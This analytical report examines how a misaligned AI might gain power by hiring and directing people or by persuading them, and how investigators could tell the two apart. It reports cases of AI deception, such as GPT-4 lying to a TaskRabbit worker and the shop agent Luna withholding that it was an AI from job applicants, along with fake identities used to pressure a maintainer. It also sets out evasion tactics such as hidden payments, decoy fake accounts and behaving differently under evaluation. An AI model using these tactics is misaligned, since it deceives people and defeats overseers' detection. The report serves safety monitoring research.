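# Signs that would show whether an AI is seeking power by organising people or by persuading them

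## Two ways an AI could gain power through people

In AI safety, power seeking means gaining resources, influence or freedom from correction beyond what an AI's principals, the people or organisations it should act for, have authorised. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as browsers, email or payment accounts. An agent that hires a van at its principal's request is not seeking power. It would be seeking power if it opened a bank account without its principal's knowledge and kept money there to pay for servers if someone tried to switch it off.

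The concern is mostly with misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals other than the ones its developers and principals intended. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2023) describes two ways ordinary training could produce misalignment. Developers often let a model act, measure the results, and reward the actions whose results they like. A model may then learn to corrupt the measurement, for example by flattering the people who judge it or falsifying the logs they look at. Researchers call this reward hacking. In the most extreme case Christiano describes, AI systems collectively disempower humanity so that nobody can later lower the reward. Alternatively, a model may come to pursue some unrelated goal and behave well in training only because bad behaviour would lead the developers to change it. This is called deceptive alignment. Christiano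 finds both plausible, and puts the probability of his conclusions at "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely.

A misaligned AI that needed human help could hire, pay and direct people, or it could change what large numbers of people believe. These two methods would leave different traces, but nobody appears to have published a tested set of signs for telling them apart. Developing one would require defining the methods precisely enough to classify a given case as one or the other.

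### Why an AI without a body might need people

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* sets out one threat model (a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about). It argues that AIs no cleverer than people could overpower humanity, largely because there could be so many of them. On Karnofsky's assumptions, the computing power that trained the first human-level system could also run several hundred million copies of it for a year, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. But people could unplug the servers running the copies, so the AIs would want what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run machines and build equipment safe from shutdown. Human allies could rent the servers and buy the land. Since the site would officially belong to humans, the authorities might find it very hard to notice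 the danger or act on it.

Karnofsky lists several ways to recruit these allies, including manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The allies would also receive valuable intellectual property and instructions for getting rich, and a footnote to the Cold Takes essay describes an AI signing a contract digitally and sending the funds itself, from a bank account or in cryptocurrency. Mass persuasion plays little part in his account. He says that by "defeat" he does not mean subtle manipulation, and he treats propaganda and misinformation as real but lesser problems. The people he describes are recruited for particular tasks, such as signing a lease.

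The philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier account, as Cold Takes summarises it, involves an AI far more intelligent than any human. The AI could manipulate human psychology and generate vast wealth, held by itself or by human allies.

Christiano's scenario, by contrast, includes no hiring or recruiting. In it, people have already handed AI systems the factories, the data centres, most of the trading and most of the monitoring of other AIs. He thinks that if all those systems turned on humanity at once, they would probably succeed. Persuasion plays only a small part, as flattery or deception of the humans who score an AI's work. Together, the scenario and Karnofsky's essay suggest that human help matters most while AIs are capable but people still own property and control access to it. Even then, an AI would have substitutes for human help. Karnofsky mentions breaking into servers and impersonating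 an ordinary customer, since nobody has to turn up in person to rent server time. These are all arguments about what could happen, and none is based on a recorded case.

### The removal test

In the **coordination-led route**, an AI gains power mainly by assigning people tasks, paying them and directing their work, and it doesn't need to change their beliefs. In the **persuasion-led route**, it gains power mainly by changing what people believe or want, so that they act for it without being paid or directed.

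We can distinguish organising from persuading by asking two questions. Would people stop helping the AI if the payments and instructions stopped? Would they stop if the payments and instructions continued but their beliefs returned to what they were before the AI reached them? The answers can combine in four ways.

| If payments and instructions stopped | If beliefs reverted | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
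| Help stops | Help continues | Coordination-led |
| Help continues | Help stops | Persuasion-led |
| Help stops | Help stops | A mixture, needing both supports |
| Help continues | Help continues | The helper had reasons of their own |

An AI agent could pose by email as a small logistics firm and pay a courier £60 to collect four hard drives from a shop and leave them in a storage unit. He would stop making deliveries if the payments and emails stopped. But he would still do the job for £60 if all his opinions about AI and politics reverted to what they were a year ago, because the AI has not influenced them.

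Now suppose a voter spends several months reading posts from accounts that an AI runs, and becomes convinced that a bill requiring an off switch on powerful AI systems would eliminate her town's jobs. She votes for the candidate who opposes the bill. Nobody has paid her or given her orders. She would have voted the same way if the AI had stopped posting a week before the election, but not if she had returned to her old opinion that week.

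The courier does believe that the £60 will arrive, and he would stay at home if he didn't. But the same is true of every employee, so a test that counted such beliefs would classify all paid work as persuasion. Expectations about pay therefore stay in place when the other beliefs are reverted. Reverting a belief also means restoring the person's earlier view, which is different from revealing the truth. The courier might well quit if he learned who his client was. The AI has deceived him, and that matters, but the deception only hides a reason to refuse. He takes the job for the money, and he would still take it if he had no view of the client, as was the case before the AI's first email.

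Neither story, as it stands, shows an AI seeking power. If the agent's principal ordered the delivery, or a campaign team directed the posts, the AI has gained nothing beyond what its principal authorised, though the principal may have done something wrong. The removal test identifies the kind of help an AI gave, but not whether its principal authorised that help.

No investigator can run the whole test, since nobody can temporarily undo a voter's beliefs. The part about money is more practical, because payments do sometimes stop. When a bank blocks them, for instance, an observer can see whether the work continues. The word "mainly" in both definitions also makes some cases hard to classify, such as a single recruit whom an AI persuades in private conversation and then directs.

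### Coerced, paid and committed

The distinction is older than AI. In *A Comparative Analysis of Complex Organizations* (revised edition 1975), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni sorted organisations by why their lower ranks comply. He distinguished three kinds of power by their means. Coercive power uses physical sanctions or the threat of them, remunerative power uses control of material rewards such as wages and commissions, and normative power uses symbolic rewards, through esteem, ritual, acceptance and the manipulation of mass media. Etzioni writes that "persuasive" would be a more eloquent name for normative power, and that he avoided it only because of its unpleasant connotations.

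He then matched each kind of power with the attitude it usually meets. Coerced people are hostile, which he calls alienative involvement. Paid people are mildly for or against, which he calls calculative involvement. People under normative power are strongly committed when it works, which he calls moral involvement. Etzioni held that these three pairs are the most common of the nine possible combinations because they work best. Pay with calculative involvement corresponds to the coordination-led route, and normative power with moral involvement corresponds to the persuasion-led route.

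Etzioni's reasons for the matching come close to the removal test. He argued that pay is partly wasted on highly committed people because they would keep performing effectively for symbolic rewards alone. A devoted party worker, for example, would still hand out leaflets if the wages stopped.

Coercion is not treated here as a separate way to gain power. An AI without a body cannot lock anyone up, and blackmail over a secret fits Etzioni's definition only loosely, because that definition concerns physical force. A blackmailed engineer keeps the same convictions and stops helping once the threats and instructions stop. By the removal test, the engineer therefore belongs in the same category as the courier, although the engineer is not paid.

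Etzioni's typology describes organisations such as prisons, firms and churches, so it is of limited use for understanding a voter who has read some posts and joined nothing. Etzioni did say that his three kinds of involvement apply to people in any social unit, so he allowed for this wider use. Lunenburg (2012), in *Compliance Theory and Organizational Effectiveness*, warns that the typology grossly oversimplifies, and notes that some teachers' unions hold their members through both pay and commitment.

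Etzioni thought such combinations less common because two kinds of power over the same people tend to weaken each other. His evidence included Robert Merton's study of a wartime bond drive, in which half of 978 respondents opposed on principle any premium or bonus for buyers because it would have spoiled the patriotism. That is some reason, though not a strong one, to expect an AI's helpers to be mostly paid or mostly persuaded. Etzioni conceded that it was still unsettled how far the tendency extends, and that some organisations avoid it by keeping the two kinds of power apart. An AI could do the same by paying some people and persuading others.

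The classic study of organisation as a means to power is *The Organizational Weapon* (1952), in which the sociologist Philip Selznick held that the strength of a disciplined communist party lay more in its organisation than in its propaganda. According to Herbert Blumer's *Review of The Organizational Weapon*, the party aimed less at indoctrinating the masses than at capturing the groups that make a society run, such as labour unions, veterans' organisations and youth groups. A small, trained membership, "deployable agents" in Selznick's phrase, would get inside a group, push rival leaders aside, make its own position look legitimate and then mobilise the group. Blumer admired the book but objected that Selznick paid too little attention to the many times the method failed, and without the failures it is hard to say how powerful the method was. Harris (1952), a hostile Marxist reviewer, denied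 in *Old Fables in New Jargon* that organisation has any force independent of politics. Selznick had partly conceded this when he wrote that "effective organization requires ideology", a line quoted in *Philip Selznick* (Betz, 1964). The party's agents were believers, and Etzioni would class them as committed. The case therefore supports only the claim that a group can gain power without convincing the public, provided it has convinced its own members. Copies of one AI that already shared a goal might not need convincing, but only pay would hold the people they hired, and Selznick's parties offer no evidence on whether that is enough.

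### Why the difference matters in practice

If a bank freezes the AI's account, the courier loses his reason to drive, but the voter is unaffected. A social media company can cut off the posts she was reading by deleting the AI's fake accounts, but the courier will still get his instructions by email. The two remedies are available to different companies, which watch different records, so a wrong guess about which route the AI is using wastes time and leaves its real source of help in place.

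The remedies probably differ in speed as well. Social psychologists have long sorted influence by what keeps it going, and *Power*, a set of notes from the University of Oregon, tabulates Bertram Raven's 1993 version. Reward and coercion depend on the person exerting the influence and need surveillance, because someone has to check that the work was done. Influence by information and argument depends on neither, so once someone is convinced, it can continue without the person who made the argument.

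Raven was writing about people, so applying the table to AI is an inference, but it implies that freezing an account would end help the AI already has, while deleting fake accounts would mostly prevent it from gaining new help. The voter stays convinced after the accounts are deleted. The University of Oregon table also includes an intermediate case. Influence based on the source's apparent expertise, or on the audience identifying with the source, needs no surveillance but depends on who the source is. If the voter had trusted one likeable online persona more than its arguments, revealing that an AI ran the persona might weaken its influence on her.

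In a Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky suggests that a single AI that had escaped its developers could recruit a few allies and grow through them. From outside, this might look like some people renting servers to run a trading strategy, and monitoring for propaganda would not detect it.

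## What makes an observation a sign of one route and not the other

Suppose an investigator finds that an AI agent keeps a bank account its principal knew nothing about. That is alarming, but it leaves open which route the agent is taking, since the money could pay couriers or buy advertisements. An observation helps to tell the routes apart only if it turns up more often under one than under the other. Its diagnostic value is how much more often, expressed as a likelihood ratio:

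likelihood ratio = share of coordination-led cases that show the sign ÷ share of persuasion-led cases that show it

The ratio changes the odds by simple multiplication:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes CIA-sponsored research on using the theorem to warn of attacks. The analysts judged how likely each new report would be if war was coming and if it wasn't, rather than estimating how likely war was. If troops seemed twice as likely to appear at a border when war was coming as when it wasn't, a computer doubled the odds of war.

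Two invented signs illustrate the arithmetic. A strong sign appears in 60% of coordination-led cases and 10% of persuasion-led ones, so its ratio is 6. An investigator who started with no preference between the routes, at odds of 1 to 1, should now put the odds of coordination at 6 to 1, or about 86%. A weak sign appears in 50% of coordination-led cases and 40% of persuasion-led ones, so its ratio is 1.25 and it would move the same investigator only to about 56%. It would take about eight independent weak signs to match the strong one. Someone who studied only coordination-led cases would think the two signs almost equally good, because they appear in 60% and 50% of those cases.

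*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter written for intelligence analysts, compares evidence that fits several hypotheses to a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is. It also advises analysts to note what is missing. If the investigator looks for the strong sign and doesn't find it, the likelihood ratio is 40 to 90, or 0.44, and the probability of coordination falls from 50% to about 31%.

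An investigator can safely multiply the ratios for several signs only if the signs are independent. Zlotnick's example is a large country that threatens a small neighbour for some time and then moves troops to the border. By then the threats have made a quiet outcome very unlikely, leaving either an invasion or extreme pressure short of one. The troop movement fits both about equally well, so its ratio is close to 1, even though with hindsight it looks like strong evidence. An AI's job advertisements and its payments to the people who answer them would be related similarly. Once an investigator has found the advertisements, the payments are no surprise, so counting both would count one fact twice.

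### Authority, human direction and route

So far the investigator has only had to choose between two routes. In practice, the investigator also has to determine whether a suspicious agent is acting beyond its authority and whether a human is behind it.

Whether an agent exceeds its authority is a separate question from whether a human is directing it. An agent that commits fraud on its principal's orders hasn't exceeded its authority. If a thief hijacks someone else's agent by hiding commands in an email it reads, the agent exceeds its authority at a human's direction. An agent told to "sort out the delivery" can choose a courier on its own initiative and stay within its authority. The case that matters here is an agent that exceeds its authority when nobody is directing it to.

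An observation can be strong evidence on one question and nearly useless on another. The ratings in this table are judgements, because nobody has measured the ratios.

| Observation | Beyond its authority? | Human behind it? | Which route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent hires couriers by email | Weak: many principals would allow it | Weak | Strong, for coordination |
| An agent hides an account from its principal | Strong | Weak: someone may have hijacked it | Weak: money buys labour or advertising |
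| Hundreds of AI-run fake accounts push one opinion | Weak: a campaign team may have ordered it | Moderate, for yes | Strong, for persuasion |

The question of authority is the hardest to answer from outside, because very few agents are seeking power. Suppose 10 agents among 1,000,000 are, and a monitoring system looks for a sign that 8 of those 10 show, along with 0.5% of the other agents. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 0.5%, or 160, far higher than for the strong sign above. But 0.5% of 999,990 is about 5,000, so the system flags roughly 5,008 agents, of which only 8, or about one in 626, are seeking power. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 125,000.

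A second sign of the same quality would help a great deal if it were independent of the first. About 6 guilty agents and 25 innocent ones would show both signs, so roughly one flag in five would be correct. But the signs probably wouldn't be independent among innocent agents. For example, an agent might both hire strangers and send many small payments because it runs a legitimate delivery firm.

Nobody knows the real base rate, the share of agents that are seeking power. Some published counts give a rough idea of how rare other kinds of misbehaviour can be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had reached outside organisations' real systems without authorisation. These were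 cybersecurity tests in which a misconfiguration had left internet access open, so the rate can't be applied to agents doing office work.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts that shared transcripts of AI systems misbehaving. Among 183,420 transcripts, they identified 698 incidents related to scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. That is about one in 263, but they chose search terms to find such posts, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. Their list of related behaviours includes power-seeking, defined as trying to get excessive or prohibited resources, which is broader than gaining power through people. Later counts are higher, with the Loss of Control Observatory recording more than 300 reported incidents in July 2026, almost double the June number (The News International, *AI loss of control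 incidents hit record high*, 2026). But calculating a base rate would also require a count of the agents that did nothing wrong.

Because guilty agents are rare, an investigator should have a separate reason to suspect that an agent has exceeded its authority before asking which route it is taking. Searching all 5,008 flagged agents for signs of hiring would pick out many innocent ones that hire people with permission, and the investigator could mistake them for agents seeking power by organising people.

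### Indications and Warning

Military analysts have long had to look for rare threats among ordinary events. After the Second World War, the United States developed a method called Indications and Warning to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. Analysts list what an enemy would probably do before attacking, watch for those actions, and prepare responses in case they see them. Each action on the list is called an indicator, and a documented case of one is called an indication.

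Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply the method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology. By loss of control they mean a hypothetical state in which an AI has departed so far from its constraints that its operators can no longer prevent or reverse the results. They propose seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation, which centres on exploiting vulnerable users or weakly supervised settings
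- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- unauthorised resource acquisition
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training
- model and behaviour drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour after release

They also propose warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 0 nobody has observed any of the indicators, and at Level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment or measurable harm, and at Level 5 control has fundamentally broken down. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people could still reverse the situation. The levels therefore measure how far things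 have gone, so an AI that had hired a thousand people could be at the same level as one that had convinced a thousand.

The indicators look more promising for separating the routes. In their summary, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list "recruiting human assistance" as a form of unauthorised resource acquisition, and they list manipulation separately. But these two indicators don't correspond to coordination and persuasion respectively, because the fuller definition in the same document, "recruiting human assistance through manipulation", combines both routes. Read strictly, that definition also excludes people who help without being manipulated, such as a courier who takes an ordinary job for ordinary pay.

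Manipulation is also a poor match for the persuasion-led route. The definition concerns individual users and operators, whom an AI might manipulate to gain access or resources. It doesn't mention changing the views of a large public, and an AI that won over voters with accurate arguments would be neither manipulating nor deceiving them.

The proposed detection methods have even less to do with either route. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest detecting unauthorised resource acquisition by looking for unusual calls to software services, unexpected network connections, odd requests for permissions, and data leaving the system. An agent with permission to send email could hire the courier without causing any of these.

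One of the Institute's own cases shows the categories overlapping. In a test before the release of GPT-4, the model got past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites, by hiring a worker through the site TaskRabbit. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The coordination-led route depends on this sort of paid help with a single task, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues file the case under deception, self-preservation and scheming because of the lie.

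The other case comes from cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. An agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer recognised the attempt and refused. In its August 2026 commentary, the Institute for Security and Technology maps the case to unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Those labels alone don't show which route the agent took. It doesn't seem to have offered any money, so the attempt was closer to persuasion, though of one person and not of a public.

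The same case shows how much judgement it takes to assign a level. One criterion for Level 4 is three or more indicators in a single case, but the Institute put this case at Level 2, along with two other incidents from the summer, because the behaviour had moved from tests into real systems and the incidents all involved resource acquisition. That rating is defensible, since the criteria for Level 4 are joined by "and/or" and the Institute knew of no resulting harm in the maintainer's case, but another reader could use the same table to assign a higher level.

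The framework was designed to monitor whether AI systems are slipping out of control, which is mostly a question of authority. Its indicators were drawn from emerging trends, expert discussions, interviews and two simulated crises, and cases of misbehaviour that fit them were documented afterwards. There is no estimate of how often each indicator appears in systems that are working normally, so none of the seven has a known likelihood ratio, even for the question they were meant to answer.

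In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear consensus in the wider field on the best warning signs of loss of control, or on which AI capabilities could lead to it. Detection relied on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little outside checking. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, attribute part of the problem to the lack of an agreed definition, which they think could lead to both false alarms and missed early warnings. A likelihood ratio also depends on a definition, because it compares how often a sign appears when a hypothesis is true with how often it appears when the hypothesis is false, and people must first agree on which cases count as true. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not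 the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (December 2026) argued that the ability to detect loss of control had still not kept pace with what AI can do.

Zlotnick's colleagues could test their method by replaying past crises whose outcomes they knew, but there is no comparable record of AIs that gained power through people by either route. So for now, any ratio someone attaches to a sign of one route is an informed guess.

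### Signs that an AI could avoid

A capable AI could read any published list of signs and then avoid everything on it. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* warns of the same difficulty with human opponents. Analysts tend to reject the possibility of deception because they see no evidence of it, but well-planned deception would leave little evidence.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. Studying a list of indicators and planning around it would be much more sophisticated. Users had noticed and posted about many of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, so the AIs involved hadn't hidden them well. Published signs could still catch careless systems, but likelihood ratios estimated from such cases would describe only those systems and make the signs look more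 reliable than they would be against a careful one.

Publishing a sign can also change its value as evidence. Zlotnick discusses President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against placing missiles in Cuba. A naive analyst might have counted the warnings as evidence that missiles were coming, but Kennedy issued them to stop the Soviet Union from sending missiles, and they did not reflect Soviet policy. A published list of signs can likewise influence the behaviour it is meant to detect. If an AI responds to the list by paying its workers differently, a ratio estimated from older cases no longer applies.

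The usual reply to this objection is to choose signs that a route cannot work without. Coordination needs instructions and some reason to follow them, usually money, while persuasion needs an audience. An AI could avoid leaving these signs only by giving up the route. The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he separated signals of a state's intentions that are easy to send from "indices", which are too hard to fake or too much a part of what the state is.

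A sign that is necessary for one route doesn't necessarily distinguish that route from the other. Suppose that every coordination-led case involves payments, and that 80% of persuasion-led cases do too, because campaigns pay for advertising and software. Payments would then be only 1.25 times as likely in a coordination-led case as in a persuasion-led one, so finding them would be weak evidence of coordination. Finding no payments at all would rule out coordination by pay. Necessary signs are therefore mostly useful for eliminating a route.

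Even that depends on investigators being able to detect the payments. If they could detect only 30% of the cases where payments occurred, they would find nothing in 70% of coordination-led cases and 76% of persuasion-led ones. The ratio for finding nothing would be 0.92, so it would hardly help distinguish the two routes. An AI could therefore obscure which route it was taking by making its payments hard to find, without giving them up.

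An AI could avoid showing some signs by changing their form. The route requires helpers to get something they value, but that might be cryptocurrency, gift cards or a promise of future reward instead of a bank transfer. A narrowly defined sign, such as a bank transfer to a stranger, is easy to look for but also easy to avoid. Broadening the definition to any benefit to any helper would make the sign hard to avoid, but it would also be hard to observe and would include a lot of innocent behaviour. According to training slides by Pherson Associates (2012), a good indicator should be both observable and unique, and here the two requirements conflict.

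An AI might also plant false signs. It could run a clumsy network of fake accounts for investigators to find while it quietly paid a few engineers. The posts would take little effort, and investigators might conclude that the AI was relying on persuasion and fail to look into the payments. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* suggests rating each piece of evidence by how easily someone could conceal or fake it. A sign that is easy to fake deserves a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than its past record would suggest. Faking the coordination-led route would probably be harder, since the AI would have to pay people to do actual work.

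A sign can distinguish the two routes only if one route needs it and the other mostly doesn't. Checking that work has been done may be such a sign. If influence through reward needs surveillance, as Raven held, an AI that paid couriers to take hard drives to a storage unit would probably ask for a photograph of them there, or pay someone else to look, whereas an AI that had changed a voter's mind would not need to inspect her ballot. No one has tested this sign, and it would not show whether an AI was seeking power, since honest delivery firms ask for the same photograph.

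## AI systems that hire and manage people

AI agents already advertise jobs and hire people, on a marketplace built for them and in a few small businesses. Nobody has shown that any of these agents was seeking power, but the cases are early evidence of how agents hire when someone has allowed it or is using them for fraud.

### A marketplace built for AI clients

RentAHuman is a website launched in February 2026 to let AI agents pay people for tasks that software cannot do, such as visiting a place and photographing it. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers. A client posts a task with a price and the number of workers needed, and workers apply. Clients can use an ordinary web page or connect software directly. The software can connect through a programming interface (API), which lets a program post a task without opening the page, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP),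 a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and services.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, analysed the 303 job posts that were publicly visible on 20 February. The site's server gave each client an identifier that showed how it had connected. Clients submitted 204 posts through the web page, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP, so 99 posts (32.7%) came through software connections. Mehta and Deshkumar call this a lower bound on posting by software, because a program can also operate a web browser and would then look like a person. The share of hiring done by AI agents could still be lower than 32.7% because, as they acknowledge, a person could be using the API directly or checking what an agent posts through MCP.

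Workers could not see any of this. The client-type field read "human" on 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 that came through software. Workers also saw only the task, not its purpose.

The median price offered was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the posts offered less than $10. Few of the posts seem to have led to paid work. By Mehta and Deshkumar's breakdown, clients filled only 0.8% of the places they advertised, and 35 of the 37 posts marked as completed showed nobody hired. The number of applications is uncertain, because the study's text gives 50,953 but its breakdown by channel adds up to 29,953. Either figure suggests that an AI with a little money could find willing people quickly, though not that it could get much work out of them.

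### Bursts, templates and return addresses

Mehta and Deshkumar looked for three signs of automation, one of which was posting in bursts. They sorted the posts from each kind of connection by time and measured the gaps between consecutive posts. The median gap was 240 seconds for posts made through software and 2,021 seconds (about 34 minutes) for posts made on the web page. The busiest MCP account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor".

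To find reused templates, they grouped posts with nearly identical titles, which gave 55 groups. They don't give separate totals for software and web posts, so readers can't calculate how much more common reuse was among the software posts.

Finally, they looked for web addresses where workers had to send results, and found outside addresses in 33 posts, 13 of which came through software. In one case the results clearly went to a program. A system called GroundAssist posted seven jobs asking workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer online. Some of its addresses began with 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. A worker who followed such a link would have reached their own machine, so probably nobody read the post before it went up.

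For bursts and outside addresses, the published counts allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of connection:

| Mark | Software connections | Web page | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next post within one minute | 41.8% | 16.7% | 2.5 |
| Next post within five minutes | 54.1% | 28.1% | 1.9 |
| Outside web address in the post | 13.1% | 9.8% | 1.3 |

These ratios are modest, and they only compare software connections with the web page. To tell whether an AI chose the goal, an investigator would need to compare jobs an AI wanted done with jobs a person wanted done and delegated to software. All three marks would probably be about equally common in both groups. A short script can post 20 jobs in ten minutes from one template, and a company with a directory of opening hours could have built GroundAssist to keep its listings correct. Mehta and Deshkumar say the timing and templates are "consistent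 with autonomous operation", but they can't rule out a human operator.

They also treat the marks as independent and point out that each of the five busiest software accounts showed at least two. But a script that fills in a template and posts the result would produce both bursts and near-identical titles, so an investigator who has already found the bursts learns little from the titles. Those five accounts made 49 of the 99 posts, so the percentages largely describe the habits of a few operators.

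The posts closest to unauthorised hiring came from an MCP account named "Cursor Agent", apparently an assistant inside a code editor. It advertised seven software and design jobs, and Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that such an assistant could do this without the developer knowing. If this one did, it exceeded its authority, but only the developer could confirm that. Another account, "Bubo Dangerson", offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and wrote, "I need a body." A hobbyist could have told an agent to write the advertisement in character, so the wording doesn't show that an AI had plans of its own.

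### Paid followers

Five of the posts were attempts to buy activity on social media. One campaign offered 500 people $1 each to follow an account, and an MCP account posted three giveaways for people who followed and commented. One of the two researchers applied for one such job, followed an Instagram page and sent a screenshot as proof. The client never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar note that platforms look for accounts that behave like bots, so these followers would pass because they are real people.

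These jobs make hiring a weaker sign that an AI is taking the coordination-led route. The paid followers are a clear case of coordination under the removal test, since they click for a dollar and need not like the page. But the client presumably wants other people to see a popular account and take it more seriously, so an AI that relied mainly on persuasion could also hire hundreds of people. An investigator who finds that an agent has been hiring should read the job descriptions before treating the hiring as evidence of either route.

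### What hiring platforms can detect

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether simple screening could have caught abusive posts. Two coders had separately labelled every post as relevant to security or not, disagreeing on 24 of the 303, and had sorted the relevant ones into classes such as account fraud, impersonation and reconnaissance. Seven rules then searched the posts for:

- requests to create accounts
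- shared passwords or logins
- payment or contact outside the site
- requests for help with one-time login codes
- demands for confidentiality or impersonation
- many places at a low price
- paid following on social media

Together the rules flagged 52 posts (17.2%), and by the published count only one flag was wrong.

That result probably overstates how well the rules work. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after finishing the labels and tested them on the same 303 posts, so they already knew what the abusive posts looked like. They argue that this order kept the rules from influencing the labels, but after the rules flagged two borderline posts, the coders discussed them again and relabelled them as abusive. Mehta and Deshkumar also left obvious tests and spam out of their count of mistakes.

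The totals are also inconsistent, because the classes of abuse add up to 35 posts but the rule test counts 51 abusive posts among the 52 flagged. If 35 is right, at least 17 of the 52 flags were wrong, or about a third. A fair test would use new posts, preferably written by people who knew the rules and wanted to get round them. Mehta and Deshkumar expect that a sophisticated client could rephrase a request or split a large job into smaller ones.

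Even perfect rules of this kind would detect fraud, not power seeking. The study cites earlier research in which about 30% of jobs on the ordinary freelance site Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating accounts or solving CAPTCHAs. That is higher than the share on RentAHuman by either count, so an abusive post isn't evidence that an AI wrote it. An AI that wanted a courier to move hard drives could describe the job honestly and break none of the rules.

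RentAHuman could have told workers which jobs were posted through software with almost no extra work, because its server already recorded this. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend showing workers this information, limiting how fast each account can post, and requiring a person's approval for large or risky jobs. The site appeared to have no moderation during the two weeks they studied. Requests for 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up for as long as the client wanted. Ordinary security software would not have helped, because the clients were using valid keys and only the text of the jobs was suspicious.

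There is only indirect evidence on whether the large job boards would notice an AI recruiting under a plausible company name. When The Markup (2026), a news organisation, advertised a post on ZipRecruiter, Glassdoor and Indeed, so many probably fake applicants replied that it withdrew the advertisement in less than a day. Few such applications arrived once it relied on its own outreach. The boards may check employers more carefully than applicants, but it would be unwise to assume that they would notice such an AI.

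### Andon Market

In 2026, an AI agent backed by a real company recruited through Indeed. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop and handed the shop to an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna received $100,000, a company card, internet access, and instructions to open a store and make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April.

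Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) counts three employees before the dismissal, at least one of them part-time.

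Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that the shop being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because this might put off good candidates before they read about the role. A summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, the company's own account of the launch, lists this among the behaviour problems the experiment revealed.

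Andon Labs was the workers' legal employer and guaranteed their pay. Fortune quotes the company as writing, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone."

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's staff handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. But Luna had stopped applying the handbook, which Andon Labs says "disappeared" from its memory. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder, says that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The Next Web reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months without taking any action under the employment contract.

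People at Andon Labs eventually stepped in. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), which quotes the company's post of 14 August, they asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna recommended dismissal. Staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, because Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation. Andon Labs described the case as "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". When the company replayed the situation with other models, the most advanced ones reached the same decision and weaker ones hesitated more.

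The headlines about an AI firing a human therefore overstate what happened. The Next Web goes further and says that every consequential decision so far had followed a human prompt. That seems too strong, because Luna apparently did the hiring alone. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's voice, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, including staff schedules, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Andon Labs told Time its managers intervene only if a decision is illegal or unethical. The prompt about the handbook doesn't fit that description, because nobody had proposed anything illegal or unethical.

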